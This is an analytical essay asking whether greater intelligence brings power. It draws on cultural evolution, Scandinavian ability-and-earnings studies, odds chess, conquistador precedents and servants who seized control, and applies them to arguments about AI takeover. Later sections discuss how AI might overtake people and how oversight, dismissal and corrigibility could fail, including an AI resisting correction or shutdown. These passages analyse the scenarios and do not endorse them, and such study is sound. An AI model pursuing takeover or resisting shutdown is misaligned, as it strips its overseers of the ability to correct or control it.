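Whether other animals have cumulative culture depends partly on the definition. Reindl and colleagues distinguish two definitions that researchers often mix up. The looser one requires only that a behaviour improve step by step as animals learn from each other. Japanese macaques may meet it, since their ways of washing food became more efficient over about 60 years. The stricter one also requires a result that no individual could have invented from scratch, such as a bow and arrow.

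In 2011 Boyd and colleagues knew of no convincing animal example that met the stricter test. The primatologist Victoria Horner was more cautious, telling National Geographic in *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* that the puzzle box experiment showed cumulative culture must be extremely rare in chimpanzees if it exists, but not that it is "totally absent".

Two experiments published in 2024 weakened the claim that only humans can learn what they could not invent. Alice Bridges and colleagues trained bumblebees to open a box in two steps, only the second of which brought a reward. Other bees failed to open it on their own, but about a third of those that spent time with a trained bee learned how. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups a puzzle box and everything they needed to operate it. None succeeded in three months. The researchers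 then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others picked up the skill. Humans devised both solutions, so the experiments show that these animals can learn such skills from others, but not that they would develop them on their own.

Also in 2024, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. In their view, human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended. The macaques' food-washing can improve until it nears a best method and then stop, whereas people who have learned to make boats can go on to make sails, charts and harbours. *The origins of human cumulative culture* also places humans at the high end of a continuum, and suggests that much of human mental ability evolved because ancestors who depended on shared knowledge needed to be good at acquiring it. If so, culture and intelligence each helped to produce the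 other, and they are not wholly separate explanations.

### Better wheels without better understanding

If most technology comes from copying and small changes, people should be able to improve a device without understanding it. Maxime Derex, Boyd and colleagues tested this in a 2019 experiment, described in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Two things affect the wheel's speed. It accelerates more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass begins high up.

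The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. The students then took a test in which they predicted the faster wheel in each of ten pairs. Between the first and fifth person, the average speed rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour, close to the maximum of about 154. The average test score stayed at about four and a half out of ten. In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory. This made the wheels no faster, because most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of the two factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better but the other one worse.

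The anthropologist Olivier Morin objected that imperfect understanding is still understanding. He told Scientific American that the students did not move the weights at random and that they avoided arrangements that made the wheel worse in both respects. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and colleagues repeated the experiment with a steel axle and a longer test, and found that understanding did rise along with speed.

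The results conflict, so it is uncertain whether people learn how a device works as they improve it. But in everyday life, people clearly follow useful practices without fully understanding them. Boyd and colleagues describe Fijian women who avoid certain fish during pregnancy. The taboo protects them from toxins, but the women give quite different reasons for it and pass on hardly any information to each other except the taboo itself.

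### Group size and the Tasmanian toolkit

A large population might be dominant simply because it has more hands, but ants are far more numerous than people and don't control what happens to them. Numbers make a better explanation when they help knowledge to accumulate. In a model that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published in 2004, everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies fall short, typically by an amount α. The copies also vary, by an amount β, so now and then a pupil surpasses the teacher. With N learners, the average change in skill per generation is

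Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Above a critical group size skill grows, and below it skill decays. If α is five times β, the critical size is about 83 people. For a skill that is harder to copy, with α seven times β, it is about 616. A shrinking group can therefore lose its most difficult techniques without anyone becoming less intelligent.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, where the toolkit became simpler after rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia. He told *Nature*, in a story excerpted by History News Network, that "it's better to be social than smart" for producing complex tools.

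Critics dispute both the model and the history. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) objects that the model amounts to the claim that a large population is more likely to contain someone very skilled, and that it works only if the best people are implausibly good. It proposes instead that people make elaborate tools where they need the extra efficiency to reduce the risk of going hungry. Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argue that the model's predictions conflict with the archaeological record, including the Tasmanian one. Among farming societies and on Pacific islands, larger populations tend to have more complex tools, but a comparison of hunter-gatherer societies found no such pattern. Contact between groups may matter more than the size of any one group.

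An experiment has not settled whether larger groups develop better techniques. Derex and colleagues (2013) put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, according to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. The students watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net in a computer game, then had 15 rounds to make them. Nets were harder to make but earned more. Between rounds, players could see their group members' scores and study one of their designs. Derex's team found that larger groups were better at both keeping and improving the techniques. But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse.

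The evidence that groups accumulate knowledge is therefore much stronger than the evidence that larger groups accumulate more of it. The Polar Inuit lost their kayaks because the people who knew how to build them died, and this explanation does not depend on any formula relating population size to knowledge.

### A Stone Age genius, elephants and gnats

The AI researcher Katja Grace applies this line of thought to machines in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. The intelligence behind Bob's advantage is mostly that of the many people who lived between Alice and him. He also benefits from coordinating with strangers through banks, shops and the internet.

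Grace concludes that a machine merely as intelligent as a person would, by itself, be in Alice's position. A machine twice as intelligent as anyone alive would not get technology twice as good, because each individual adds only a tiny amount to what a society has. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, working on it. Grace allows for exceptions. In a branch of mathematics where the hardest problem anyone can solve depends on the best few mathematicians, a machine slightly better than them would be ahead of all of humanity.

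The comparison between Alice and Bob changes the society but keeps human brains the same, so it shows that culture makes an enormous difference among humans, not that intelligence was unimportant in getting culture started. A gorilla raised in Bob's house could not live as Bob does, because it lacks a human brain.

Grace's other example is that elephants are much more intelligent than gnats, but do not rule them or have obviously more control over the environment. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths, and adds that "cognitive abilities" is a vague term, since a calculator is better at sums than any person but does not dominate anyone. If greater intelligence generally brought control, more intelligent species would tend to control less intelligent ones, which is not what we see among animals.

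A defender of the argument can reply that intelligence brings dominance only above the threshold at which culture accumulates. Most of what an elephant learns dies with it or its herd, so elephants gain little lasting advantage from being cleverer than gnats. Once a species can keep its discoveries and build on them, even slow improvement becomes overwhelming over thousands of generations. This would explain why intelligence has helped humans so much more than other animals. It also fits how recently human technology pulled ahead. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich write in *The cultural evolution of technology* that, until recently, human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals with limited minds and no cultural learning. Culture's advantage was that it produced useful tools much faster than genetic evolution could.

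The reply is plausible but hard to test, because only one species is clearly above the threshold. It also changes the premise. According to the theory, as described in a *Book Review* of Henrich's work, the turning point came when humans became capable of cumulative learning, not when they reached some level of IQ. Learning from others is a mental ability, so intelligence in the broad sense is still part of the explanation. But humans would then dominate gorillas because humans are above the threshold and gorillas are below it. A machine more intelligent than people would also be above it. To predict that humans would end up like gorillas, someone would have to argue either that there is a higher threshold or that machines would accumulate knowledge so much faster than people that the effect would be the same.

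### What machines could inherit

Pinker argues that humans prevailed because they could change their methods in hours, while other species needed generations. If he is right, people facing a hostile machine would be better off than armadillos facing people, because they could notice a new tactic and respond to it. The machine would have a comparable advantage only if it could invent and carry out new methods much faster than people and their institutions could react. If cooperation was decisive instead, the ability of one machine matters less than how well many machines work together.

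On the cultural account, whether machines prevail depends on how much human knowledge they can acquire. Developers already train language models on a large part of what people have written, so these systems do not start in Alice's position. People can follow a recipe or a Fijian taboo correctly without knowing why it works, and language models may learn in much the same way. Grace guesses that AI systems will easily do better than humans at extracting information from this shared knowledge and at coordinating. If so, the cultural explanation undermines the usual argument for expecting machines to prevail but does not make that outcome less likely.

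A skilled hunter has to teach each pupil separately and some of the skill is lost, whereas a copy of a trained model has everything the original learned. In Henrich's equation, copying would reduce α, the typical loss, to zero. An epidemic could not wipe out a skill such as kayak building as long as someone kept a copy of a model that had it. But identical copies have no variation, so β would also be zero and skill would stay the same. Improvements would have to come from further training, experiment or instances that had learned different things.

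Other knowledge is harder to get from text. The Polar Inuit could describe a kayak but not build one, and Amundsen had to live beside people who knew how to sew the clothes and find the seals. In many trades, people still pass on some skills mostly by demonstration. A machine could acquire these skills by watching, practising or controlling suitable equipment, if someone gave it the chance. Objects also contain knowledge. Grace's example is a factory, whose owner benefits from everything its builders worked out, even if nobody wrote it down. A machine that had read every engineering textbook would still need access to the factory to benefit in the same way.

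Bob's position in society matters as much as what he knows. He can sign a contract, open a bank account, vote and call the police, and other people will generally cooperate. A machine does not gain a place in these institutions by reading about them. Grace points out that a person's power varies enormously with whether others employ, pay or listen to them, and that people might choose to grant AI systems few of these advantages. If the systems' owners keep the proceeds of their work, the systems may contribute a great deal to shared technology without gaining much power themselves.

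## How far ability outweighs other sources of power

A brilliant newcomer with no money, allies or official position usually has less influence than a mediocre minister. Even if ability helps an agent gain power, the forecast that machines will take control also requires that ability outweigh the wealth, numbers, authority and trust that people start with. Grace objects that the usual argument simply assumes this, and she knows of no reason to believe it.

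### Authority and cooperation

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes mostly from having enough authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and much less from clever scheming. He writes that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives its president great authority. A president who leaves office loses most of this power at once but is no less intelligent. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning and little else.

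Patel also thinks intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but the work of many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways. He finds this more plausible than a single machine outthinking the rest of the world.

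This argument explains how people exercise power better than it explains how they get it. Trump had to win elections to get a president's authority, and winning elections takes ability of some kind. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drives, but points out that developers currently train AI systems for tasks such as coding, which have little to do with gaining power. One reader of his post asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence matters a good deal, even though presidents are not the most intelligent people in the country.

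### Politicians, chief executives and high earners

Sweden has unusually good data on whether more capable people gain more power. For decades it tested nearly all young men before military service, usually at 18. They took a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and psychologists interviewed them to assess traits such as emotional stability and initiative. Because the men were tested before their careers began, later success cannot have raised their scores.

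Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the scores to records of more than 200,000 people who stood for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won seats. They had test scores only for men born from 1951 to 1980. On the cognitive test, mayors scored on average 0.68 standard deviations above the male population, and members of parliament 0.84 above. (A standard deviation measures spread and equals 15 points on most IQ scales.) Family background explains only part of this difference. The gap in cognitive scores between elected politicians and their siblings was 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population.

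But the most intelligent groups were not the most powerful. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the professions Dal Bó and colleagues compared, and lawyers and academic social scientists also outscored mayors. Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, although members of parliament scored higher.

The results for business leaders are similar. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) covers 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets) was in the top 17 per cent of men for cognitive ability. Half of these executives therefore came from that group, so a man in it was about five times as likely to run a large company as a man outside it.

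That is a big advantage, but it leaves a lot unexplained. The psychologists' score predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive test did. The median large-company chief executive was in the top 5 per cent on a combination of both scores and height. Yet for every large-company chief executive, there were more than a hundred male managers who had a better combination than that median and never ran a large company in those seven years. The three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chief executives received.

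Among the highest earners, more ability may not bring more money. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive ability scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their later earnings. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned slightly less. Linköping University (2023) said in a statement on the study that people with extraordinary wages showed no more cognitive merit than people who earned half as much.

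| Swedish men | Typical cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean | Men who score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.68 | about 25% |
| Members of parliament | 0.84 | about 20% |
| Chief executives of large companies | about 0.95 | 17% |
| Men earning over €60,000 | about 1 | about 16% |

The researchers suggested that extreme success owes more to family resources or luck than to ability. But as Fortune (2023) pointed out, they did not account for non-cognitive abilities such as motivation and social skill, which were the best predictors of who became a chief executive.

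The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish conscripts and found that average ability rose faster and faster towards the top of the earnings distribution. In the highest-earning 1 per cent, 29 per cent of the men had the highest possible score. He could not explain why Finland differed from Sweden. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024), in *Steeper at the Top*, found the same pattern in Norway as in Finland, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. They also found that men with the lowest scores were almost entirely absent from the top.

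In all three countries, the top earners scored roughly one standard deviation above ordinary earners, though the studies disagree about whether ability keeps rising with income at the top. *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, linked these results to the claim that the best performers in nearly any field are extremely smart. That claim goes too far, because the average score among Finland's top earners was at the 80th percentile, which means one in five Finnish men scored higher than that average.

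Income and office are rough measures of power, and these studies cover only men in three rich, stable democracies. Within those limits, they support both Patel and Patel's critic. People with little ability rarely reach the top, but most people with high ability don't reach it either. Grace cites a similar result in dollars. An IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, goes with roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more income a year, which doesn't give a person control over others.

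### Abler nations

Patel takes his claim about groups from the economist Garett Jones, who argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that test scores matter much more for nations than for individuals. Jones estimates that one extra IQ point is associated with about 1 per cent higher wages for a person and about 6 per cent higher average income for a country. He attributes most of the difference to spillovers. People with higher scores tend to save and cooperate more, which also benefits their neighbours. Some products, such as semiconductors, also need many skilled people working together.

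The national figure is much less reliable than the Swedish data. Richer countries have better schools, food and health care, all of which raise test scores, so the correlation partly reflects the effect of wealth on scores. Many of the national averages also come from small or unrepresentative samples, especially in poor countries. Ability could plausibly have large spillovers, but we can't estimate their size from this correlation.

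If Jones is right, it matters who benefits from the spillovers of intelligent machines. Most of the gains may go to people, as they did with Trevithick's engine. The machines would be like a nation of able people only if they cooperated mainly with each other.

### Do people differ too little?

A defender of the argument about machines can reply that all these data come from a very narrow range of intelligence. If the cleverest person is only slightly more intelligent than the average one, we would expect money and connections to decide who gets ahead. A machine might be so far outside this range that these advantages would hardly matter.

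Grace doubts that people are so alike, and her evidence is chess. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With equal ratings, each player expects 50 per cent of the points. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 91 per cent, and an 800-point lead gives about 99 per cent.

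The best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 points apart, according to Grace, so under the formula the worst would score about one point in 100,000 games against the best. The gap between an amateur and a player who moves at random is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. Unless that gap is near the top of this estimate, the human range is large compared with the range below it. Grace adds that computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, so they took about forty years to cross the human range.

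Her evidence shows that people can differ enormously at a demanding mental task. However, the differences in chess come largely from years of practice, and people probably differ less in general intelligence. We also can't infer from a wide human range what happens beyond it. Chess engines offer some evidence about that, because they are now so much better than people that they can give away pieces and still have a chance of winning.

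### Chess without a queen

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that until 2023 even the best engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000, roughly strong club level, under such handicaps. The volunteers behind the engine Leela Chess Zero then trained versions of it to play without a knight or a queen. Grandmasters now lose to these versions regularly, at least in fast games.

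| Engine starts without | Opponent | Time for each player | Engine's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | a few minutes (blitz) | 88% |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 68% |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 75% |
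| Rook | Club players and masters in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% |
| Queen (opponent lacks a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 41% |

The scores against Nakamura, one of the world's best players, come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the engine. Kaufman reports that Nakamura expected the missing rook to make more of a difference. Nakamura also drew an even faster match in which the engine played without a queen.

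Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games in which the engine gave up a queen for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, but only Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded. He won by 20 points to 14, despite a losing record on his first day. The engine often steered towards blocked positions, where its opponents couldn't easily use their extra material, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

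Thinking time greatly affects these results. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in which 19 players faced the engine under slow tournament conditions, with prize money for wins and draws. The engine won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, and its 71 per cent score corresponds to a 155-point lead under the Elo formula, so it played like someone rated 2321. Against the top-50 grandmasters in blitz, with the same handicap, it played like someone rated 2909. The engine played at blitz speed in both settings, so most of this gap of nearly 600 points comes from the extra time its opponents in Jerusalem had to think.

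Time also mattered in Liang's match against the engine without a knight. All six of his losses came in the ten games with 3 minutes per player plus 2 seconds a move, according to Leela Chess Zero (2025), and in the other four he won one and drew three. Kaufman estimates that at slow speeds a player rated about 2400 would break even against the engine without a rook, and one rated about 2600 against the engine without a knight. The best grandmasters are rated well above both. So a superhuman player can overcome the loss of a rook if people have to move quickly, but the best human players should still win if they can take their time.

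There seems to be no fixed exchange rate between ability and resources, even within chess. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) suggests that the engine loses about 70 rating points for each point of material it gives up, counting a knight as 3 points and a rook as 4.6. At that rate, giving up a rook instead of a knight should lower the engine's rating by about 112 points, but Kaufman's later estimates for slow chess put the difference at 200.

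The engine's success also depends on its skill at exploiting human mistakes. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will find the best replies, so when it is a queen down it rates every move as losing and has little basis for choosing between them. The specialised versions choose moves that people tend to answer badly. With the older search method, the queen-odds version played best when its developers limited it to about 800 positions per move, which is very few for a chess engine. Changing how it modelled the opponent raised its rating against people online by another 150 points. An agent that is brilliant at solving problems may therefore be much less good at overcoming stronger opponents, unless it also understands their mistakes.

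*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* raises the possibility that online results overstate the engine's strength, but this matters less in Jerusalem, where players had money at stake and plenty of time. The bigger problem is that chess, like the games Patel complains about, doesn't let players bring in allies, change the rules or refuse to play. These restrictions favour the engine, because people facing a hostile machine could do all three. On the other hand, an engine that starts a rook down cannot build another, whereas a hostile machine might acquire resources as it went along.

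### Cortés and Pizarro

Wars have no such restrictions, and small forces have occasionally beaten far larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from these conquests, and from Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, that a small AI force could take over much of the world.

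Kokotajlo argues that the Spaniards defeated the Aztecs and the Incas with only modest advantages, and he does not claim that they were more intelligent. They had better weapons and ships, and experience that helped them in war and diplomacy, but this was long before the industrial revolution. They also knew little about the places they invaded and sometimes fought each other. He argues that an AI system, likewise, might not need an overwhelming technological lead to win.

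Historians give much of the credit to disease and local allies. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520, killing hundreds of his men. Smallpox reached the city a few months later and killed much of the population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed the emperor Huayna Capac before Pizarro arrived. His sons Huáscar and Atahualpa then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro captured him. After readers pressed him on the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos and disruption. Disease does not explain Afonso's victories, but he mostly seized ports and fortresses rather than conquering an empire on land.

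The objection about allies is more damaging. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall writes that native allies usually outnumbered the Spaniards they fought beside. At the siege of Tenochtitlan, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that wanted the Aztecs defeated for their own reasons. So it is misleading to say that 500 men conquered an empire. Restall does count steel weapons among the main causes of the Spanish victory, along with disease and divisions among the native peoples.

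Kokotajlo could reply that winning allies is an ability, which a machine might have. That is partly right, because Cortés was good at exploiting quarrels he had only just learned about. But the quarrels predated him, and the Tlaxcalans had their own armies. A machine would likewise need to find people who saw it as a useful ally against other people, and rivalry between states or companies might supply them.

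Choosing only famous victories also makes conquest look easier than it was. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had earlier sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528. Their weapons and experience were similar to those of the successful conquistadors, but only four of them survived. The conquests therefore show that a small force with moderate advantages can sometimes win, particularly against a divided opponent, but they are little evidence of how often it would.

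### How a small lead in growth adds up

A machine might also overtake people without fighting, by accumulating resources faster. Grace uses two imaginary people, Charlotte and David, to separate two claims about this. The first is that if Charlotte has more control than David now, her share will tend to grow. The second is that if Charlotte is more intelligent, her share will grow even though David starts with more of everything else. The argument about machines depends on the second claim, which Grace sees no theoretical reason to accept.

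Compound growth could supply a reason if more intelligence meant a higher rate of return. Suppose that one party has 1 per cent of the world's resources and everyone else has 99 per cent. Both grow, but the smaller party's holdings grow 10 percentage points a year faster, continuously compounded. The ratio of its holdings to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and after t years is

(1/99) × e^(0.1t),

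where e is about 2.718. The two sides are level when e^(0.1t) reaches 99, so t = ln 99 / 0.1, or about 46 years. With a lead of only 1 percentage point, it takes ten times as long, about 460 years.

| Starting share | Years to draw level, with a 10-point lead | Years to draw level, with a 1-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 220 |
| 1% | 46 | 460 |
| One millionth | 138 | 1,380 |

How much faster a party grows matters far more than how much it starts with. A party that starts with a millionth of the world's resources has ten thousand times less than one that starts with a hundredth, but takes only three times as long to catch up. If superior ability produced a large and lasting lead in growth, people's head start would protect them for decades or a century or so, but not permanently.

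The most important assumption is that the more capable party keeps what it gains. If taxes, wages or payments to its owners reduce a 10-point lead to 2 points, catching up takes 230 years instead of 46. Confiscating nine-tenths of its holdings early on sets it back by about 23 years. Law and ownership could greatly slow a more capable party, or stop it from catching up by taking its whole advantage each year.

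The lead must also last, but other people can copy a successful method or buy the same technology, as they did with the steam engine. Returns also tend to fall as an investor grows, because someone who profits from underpriced shares eventually runs out of them. Finally, the calculation treats the faster-growing side as a single party. If that side consists of a thousand machines with different goals, none of them is close to holding half the world's resources when together they do.

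A 10-point lead for half a century also requires a very strong assumption about how far better decisions can raise growth. The Swedish and Finnish studies show that more able men earn more, but a higher salary isn't a permanently higher rate of growth. For a machine to keep growing that much faster, there must always be better decisions left for it to find.

### Where better thinking stops paying

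Grace calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom", and some tasks have none. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence would do no better than a careful child. Other tasks have a little headroom, such as designing forks, which Grace guesses are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be. A brilliant designer might improve them slightly but would gain little power by it.

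A task can also lack headroom because it is too complicated. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors in the initial measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Better methods can improve a forecast for the next few days, but nobody, however intelligent, could tell from today's measurements whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year. Politics and war may be similar. Cortés, for example, could not have planned for the smallpox epidemic that helped him conquer Mexico. If they are similar, elaborate schemes will go wrong for reasons that nobody could have foreseen, and a cleverer plotter will have less of an advantage than it seems.

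In other cases, progress is limited by something other than thinking. Grace expects that AI could bring rapid progress in sciences where thought is the main bottleneck, but not in medicine. A machine might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to wait to see how it affected patients.

In contests, however, being slightly better than an opponent can be enough to win. A prosecutor who argues a little better than the defence may win many more cases, but if both sides get better lawyers, the verdicts may be much the same. Grace points out that people will use AI tools too, so the relevant gap is between independent machines and people with good tools, which may be much smaller than the gap between machines and people on their own.

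The headroom in a contest also depends on how well the other side plays. A chess player who starts a rook ahead can beat any opponent by avoiding serious mistakes, so an engine giving rook odds can win only if its opponent makes one. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat the engine at rook odds played with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another engine, while some of the losers managed 90 to 92 per cent. Grace guesses that most tasks have plenty of headroom, but she regards it as an open question, and nobody has measured it for the tasks that would matter most, such as persuading voters or commanding an army.

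## How less capable parties keep control of more capable ones

In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, asked BBC listeners how many examples they knew of "a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent thing". According to Common Dreams, he could think of only one, a baby controlling its mother. If such cases are really that rare, people can't expect to keep control of machines more capable than themselves, however much money and authority they start with.

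Even Hinton's exception is doubtful. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed, but it can't replace her. It relies on her caring about it, and she makes nearly all the decisions. Hinton has since recommended the same arrangement for AI, saying that developers should give it "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Such instincts would do more to make machines look after people than to give people control. In August 2026 he said that people would not keep control of AI by outthinking it, but that they might still make it benevolent "because we're still in control" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

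Two Guardian readers thought Hinton had missed some obvious cases (Withers and Burt, 2025, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence has a surprising blindspot*). Burt cited slavery and political oppression. Slave owners were no more intelligent than the people they enslaved, but they had weapons and the law on their side.

### Obedient experts and servants who took over

Less capable parties often keep control peacefully, too. Voters govern through officials who know far more than they do about tax or sewage. Shareholders own companies they could not run, and patients decide whether surgeons operate on them. In Sweden, doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the members of parliament who make the laws on health care. These gaps are small compared with the one Hinton fears, but they show that the more capable party doesn't automatically end up in charge.

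Other masters lost control of the people who worked for them. The Merovingian kings of the Franks employed a mayor of the palace to run the royal household. During the seventh century the mayors came to command armies and hand out royal land, and one family made the office hereditary. Several of the kings were children. When the king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel ruled without one. His son Pippin deposed the last Merovingian king in 751 and took the crown.

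Al-Salih, the sultan of Egypt, bought young Turkish slaves and trained them as elite soldiers, known as Mamluks. They had no families or allies in Egypt, so they depended on him. After he died in 1249, his son began to promote his own followers over the Mamluks, and within months they murdered the son. Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until 1517.

In Japan, the imperial court gave Minamoto no Yoritomo the title of shogun, or supreme commander, in 1192, after his warriors had won a civil war. When the retired emperor Go-Toba tried to overthrow the shogunate in 1221, the shogunate exiled him to a remote island. Military rulers governed in the emperors' name for most of the period until 1868.

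These servants took control because they had soldiers, and we have no reason to think they were much more intelligent than their masters. The cases therefore don't support Hinton's rule, but they show how someone with full legal authority can lose control to the people who carry out their orders.

| Who delegated to whom | Could they judge the results? | Could they turn to someone else? | Could they dismiss them? | What did the more capable party need from them? |
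|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters to ministers | Roughly | Yes, opposition parties | Yes, at elections | Votes |
| Shareholders to managers | Mostly, from the accounts | Yes, other managers | Yes, through the board | Pay |
| Patients to surgeons | Partly, with help from other doctors | Yes, other surgeons | Yes, before the operation | Consent and fees |
| Frankish kings to mayors | Yes | Hardly | Not by the end | A royal name to govern in |
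| The sultan's son to the Mamluks | Yes | He tried | No | Very little |
| Japanese emperors to shoguns | Yes | Sometimes, other warriors | No, as Go-Toba found | A title |

Voters, shareholders and patients keep control because they can dismiss the more capable party, have alternatives to it, and have something it needs. Legal authority does not explain the difference, because all six parties had it. The ability to judge results does not explain it either, since the last Merovingian king presumably knew who was running his kingdom.

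### Would these conditions hold for AI systems?

Companies own their AI systems, and the law lets them change a system or switch it off. This authority is useful as long as people with enough force are willing to uphold the law, which they weren't for the sultan's son. Legal authority can still slow a transfer of power. The mayors governed in the kings' names for generations before they dared to take the throne, and an earlier attempt in the 650s ended with a mayor's execution.

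The ability to judge results matters more for AI than it did in the historical cases, because the gap in understanding could be much wider. People can tell whether a bridge stands without knowing how to design one, but it's much harder to tell whether a machine's economic plan was good, since the effects take decades and nobody sees what another plan would have done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that someone may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that people can contest an abuse of power only if they can recognise one. Patients partly solve this problem by asking another surgeon, and people could ask another AI system, but they would have to know whether that system was honest.

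Dismissing an AI system is easy at present, since an operator can stop a program and a customer can switch to a rival's. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on AI systems that act by themselves, particularly if they have already done something irreversible. A hospital may be unable to use even a working switch if it has no other way to run its wards. A system with its own goals might also resist. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, and nobody knows whether corrigibility can be guaranteed in a system capable of resisting.

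AI systems depend on people more completely than the mayors depended on their kings. People build the chips, run the power stations and repair the data centres, and a machine that got rid of these workers too early would soon stop working. This protection would weaken as machines took over those jobs. The Mamluks also show that dependence on one person may not carry over to that person's successor.

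### What it costs to delegate

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task and an agent is whoever carries it out. The agent often knows more than the principal and wants something different. Suppose an owner hires a manager for a project that will bring in 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 80 per cent if the manager works hard and 50 per cent if he doesn't, and hard work costs him the equivalent of 6. An owner who could watch him would pay him 6 to work hard and keep 74 on average. An owner who sees only whether the project succeeds has to offer a bonus for success, b, that is large enough to make hard work worthwhile:

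0.8b − 6 ≥ 0.5b.

The bonus must therefore be at least 20. The manager receives 16 on average, 10 more than his effort costs him. Economists call this extra 10 an agency rent. The owner keeps 64, which is less than 74 but more than the 50 she would get if she offered no bonus and he made no effort.

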